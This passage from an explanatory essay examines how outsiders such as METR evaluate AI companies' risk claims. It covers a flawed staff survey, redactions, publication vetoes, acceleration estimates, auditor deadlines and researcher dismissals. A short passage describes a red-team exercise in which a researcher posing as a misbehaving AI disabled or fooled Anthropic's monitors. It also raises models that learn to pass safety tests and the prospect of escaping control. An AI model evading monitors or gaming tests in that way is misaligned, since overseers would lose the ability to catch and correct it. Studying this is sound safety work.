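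The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, which few people would find reassuring.

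The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for the next, more serious level of risk). The first line told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw nothing improper in stating the survey's purpose, but thought the title and opening line could plausibly make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. It thought the label might also lead them to understate what the model could do.

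Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent direct messages to only these five because their answers implied more risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Rechecking only one kind of answer can bias a count even if nobody feels any pressure. As an invented example, suppose 4 of 16 employees think the model will meet the threshold, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. Three of the 4 believers and 3 of the 12 doubters say yes, which makes 6. If the company goes back to only those 6, it corrects the 3 doubters but misses the believer who said no by mistake, so it counts 3 believers instead of 4. Asking all 16 again would have given the right total. The error here is small, but rechecking only the yes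 answers can only lower the count.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no in its report. METR considered this a significant flaw in how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote an updated version of its review without this objection.

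### Weak evidence for a conclusion METR shared

METR's most serious objections to the survey were that low answers were missing and that people may not be able to judge AI's effect on their own work. It rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues, but the small sample does limit what anyone can infer. Even if the 15 respondents were a random sample of the company's researchers, their agreement would be compatible with about 18% of their colleagues thinking the opposite.

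It also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning from the survey. An AI system that ran and analysed every experiment while people chose what to study could speed up AI progress enormously without fully replacing a researcher, so the survey's key question would not have detected it.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

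METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. It also wanted neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how much access each respondent had had to the model and for how long. These changes would take almost no effort. METR also suggested tracking measures such as research spending and the efficiency of the company's algorithms. Such measures are useful to a company worried about its employees' stake in the outcome because they don't depend on what anyone hopes the answer will be.

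### Which way the employees' interests pointed

METR found no evidence that anyone had answered dishonestly. It thought people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to expect strong pressure in these follow-ups, of which it had seen only summaries. An employee who had misunderstood the threshold also had a good reason to change her answer once somebody explained it.

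It isn't clear which answer would have suited the employees. If crossing the threshold would bring expensive safeguards or delay a release, employees with shares had a reason to understate the model's abilities. But shares can rise when investors think a company's models are powerful, and people tend to be proud of what they have built. An employee worried about safety might have wanted the model to cross the threshold so that the company would take more precautions.

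SmarterX reported that the same 16 people estimated the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with an average of 152%. People determined to make the model look weak wouldn't answer that way. "Very useful, but not dangerous" is the ideal description of a product, though honest staff would also say it about a model that could work alone for days but couldn't manage a week-long task, which is how these staff described it.

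A single case can't separate these explanations, and no published study has randomly given AI company staff larger or smaller stakes and compared their judgments of the same model. Comparing employees with many shares to those with few would be a poor substitute, because long-serving staff may both own more shares and know more about the models. A company could more easily randomise the wording, giving half its staff the original survey and half a neutral one. It would need many more than 16 people, because with eight in each group, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5% level even if one person answered "likely" in one group and five did in the other.

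### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's own research led it to doubt how well people can judge AI's effect on their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 programmers doing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

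The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

These programmers didn't work for an AI company, so their mistake was probably honest. They overrated how much AI helped them, and employees who do the same should be too quick to say that a model could replace a researcher. The trial is therefore a good reason to expect large errors in the Anthropic survey, but it doesn't suggest that the staff understated the risk.

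The slowdown did not last. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger METR experiment with newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot on those tasks. The programmers' preferences therefore affected the data even though the trial was randomised, because they could choose which tasks to submit.

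### From a staff survey to measured acceleration

By August, the question had changed from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month included a new threshold for automated AI research. It stated publicly that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR had access to a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

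The public wording agreed with the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. This omission matters even if nobody lied, because an overseer with a stake has the most to gain from a small adjustment near a threshold, where readers also most need to know the margin of error. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

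On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration. Its team had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

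Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also looked at informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated these polls as very loose evidence. Besides the problem of calibration, even an accurate answer would be weak evidence of how fast the models were improving, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

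METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

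The explanation is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. Buyers can assume the worst when a seller who could easily prove a claim stays silent, but readers can't do that with each redaction, because either motive could explain it. METR's terms helped a little by letting it reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

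Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it didn't concede METR's point about July. The timing doesn't show that METR's reviews prompted the statement, because Anthropic had been watching the same trend itself.

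### Who pays the reviewers and who can stop them

Anthropic did not pay METR for these reviews. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, according to its *Updates* page. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies, and it can't do this kind of work unless they give it access.

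Control over publication changed from one project to the next.

| What METR published in 2026 | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|
| May: review of the February report on automated research | Veto or redact it |
| May: risk report covering several companies | Redact some information, but not approve or block the report |
| September: summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit the text |
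| October: review of the August report on misalignment | Veto or redact it |
| November: acceleration assessment and review of the August report on automated research | Redact non-public information |

METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* improved on earlier arrangements, although METR warned that it had not designed the project to provide robust accountability. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the Mythos summary, Anthropic could change it, and METR approved the final text. The October review came under the older terms because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, before announcing new terms. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

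To its credit, Anthropic had not redacted anything in May either, and it let METR publish the finding that its evidence was inadequate. But a veto can distort the public record even without redactions, because the reviews a company dislikes most may never appear. METR's one safeguard in May was that it could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had followed.

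In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

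Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that such a team could not hold the company to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. Anthropic can also take away any power METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

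The objection about power is hard to answer. The one about ties is harder to judge, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. METR could still have a subtler bias toward Anthropic, since agents on a flat fee still leaned toward their clients in Moore and colleagues' experiments. It could also be biased the other way, because donors who pay for warnings about catastrophic risk may be more impressed by alarming results. The November assessment provides a little evidence against this, since METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

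Some of METR's work depends less on anyone's opinion. In the spring of 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes made while planning the attacks. A second team could repeat this test, but couldn't repeat a judgment that risk is "very low".

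### The auditors due by the end of December

Other companies will soon have outside reviewers too. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

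If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The companies could copy the reform that worked there, which included assigning auditors at random. But random assignment works best when there are many competent auditors, and few firms yet know how to evaluate an advanced AI model.

A bigger difficulty is that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and their own tests may measure little more than how well a model has learned to pass them. An auditor therefore has to offer a personal judgment, the kind of evidence that a stake or a friendship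 can most easily bias. Cotra would prefer companies to publish more of the evidence, so that many people with different interests could argue about what it means.

### OpenAI's dismissals and the cost of candour

Outside reviewers learn a lot from talking to employees, who have to decide how frank to be. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

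OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

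The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning staff, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful. But if Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI punished a researcher for the kind of conversation that outside evaluation depends on.

Colleagues may become more cautious whichever account is true, because they have to guess what they can safely say. Suppose an employee would forfeit $1 million in shares if she lost her job, and news of the dismissals raises her estimate of the chance of being fired for speaking frankly to an evaluator from 1% to 3%. Her expected loss from a frank conversation rises from $10,000 to $30,000. She will act on her estimate even if it is too high. A $1,000 payment for an accurate forecast would do little to change her mind, and a compensation rule that cancelled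 her gain from a model's release would not reduce this expected loss.

Before the work starts, a developer could agree with the evaluator on a written list of what staff may discuss and through which channels. Employees would then know what they could say without risking dismissal, and the company could more easily show that it had dismissed someone for disclosing secrets rather than for criticism. The list would work best if someone outside the company could hear appeals from dismissed employees, because staff who distrust their employer have little reason to trust how it interprets its own rules.
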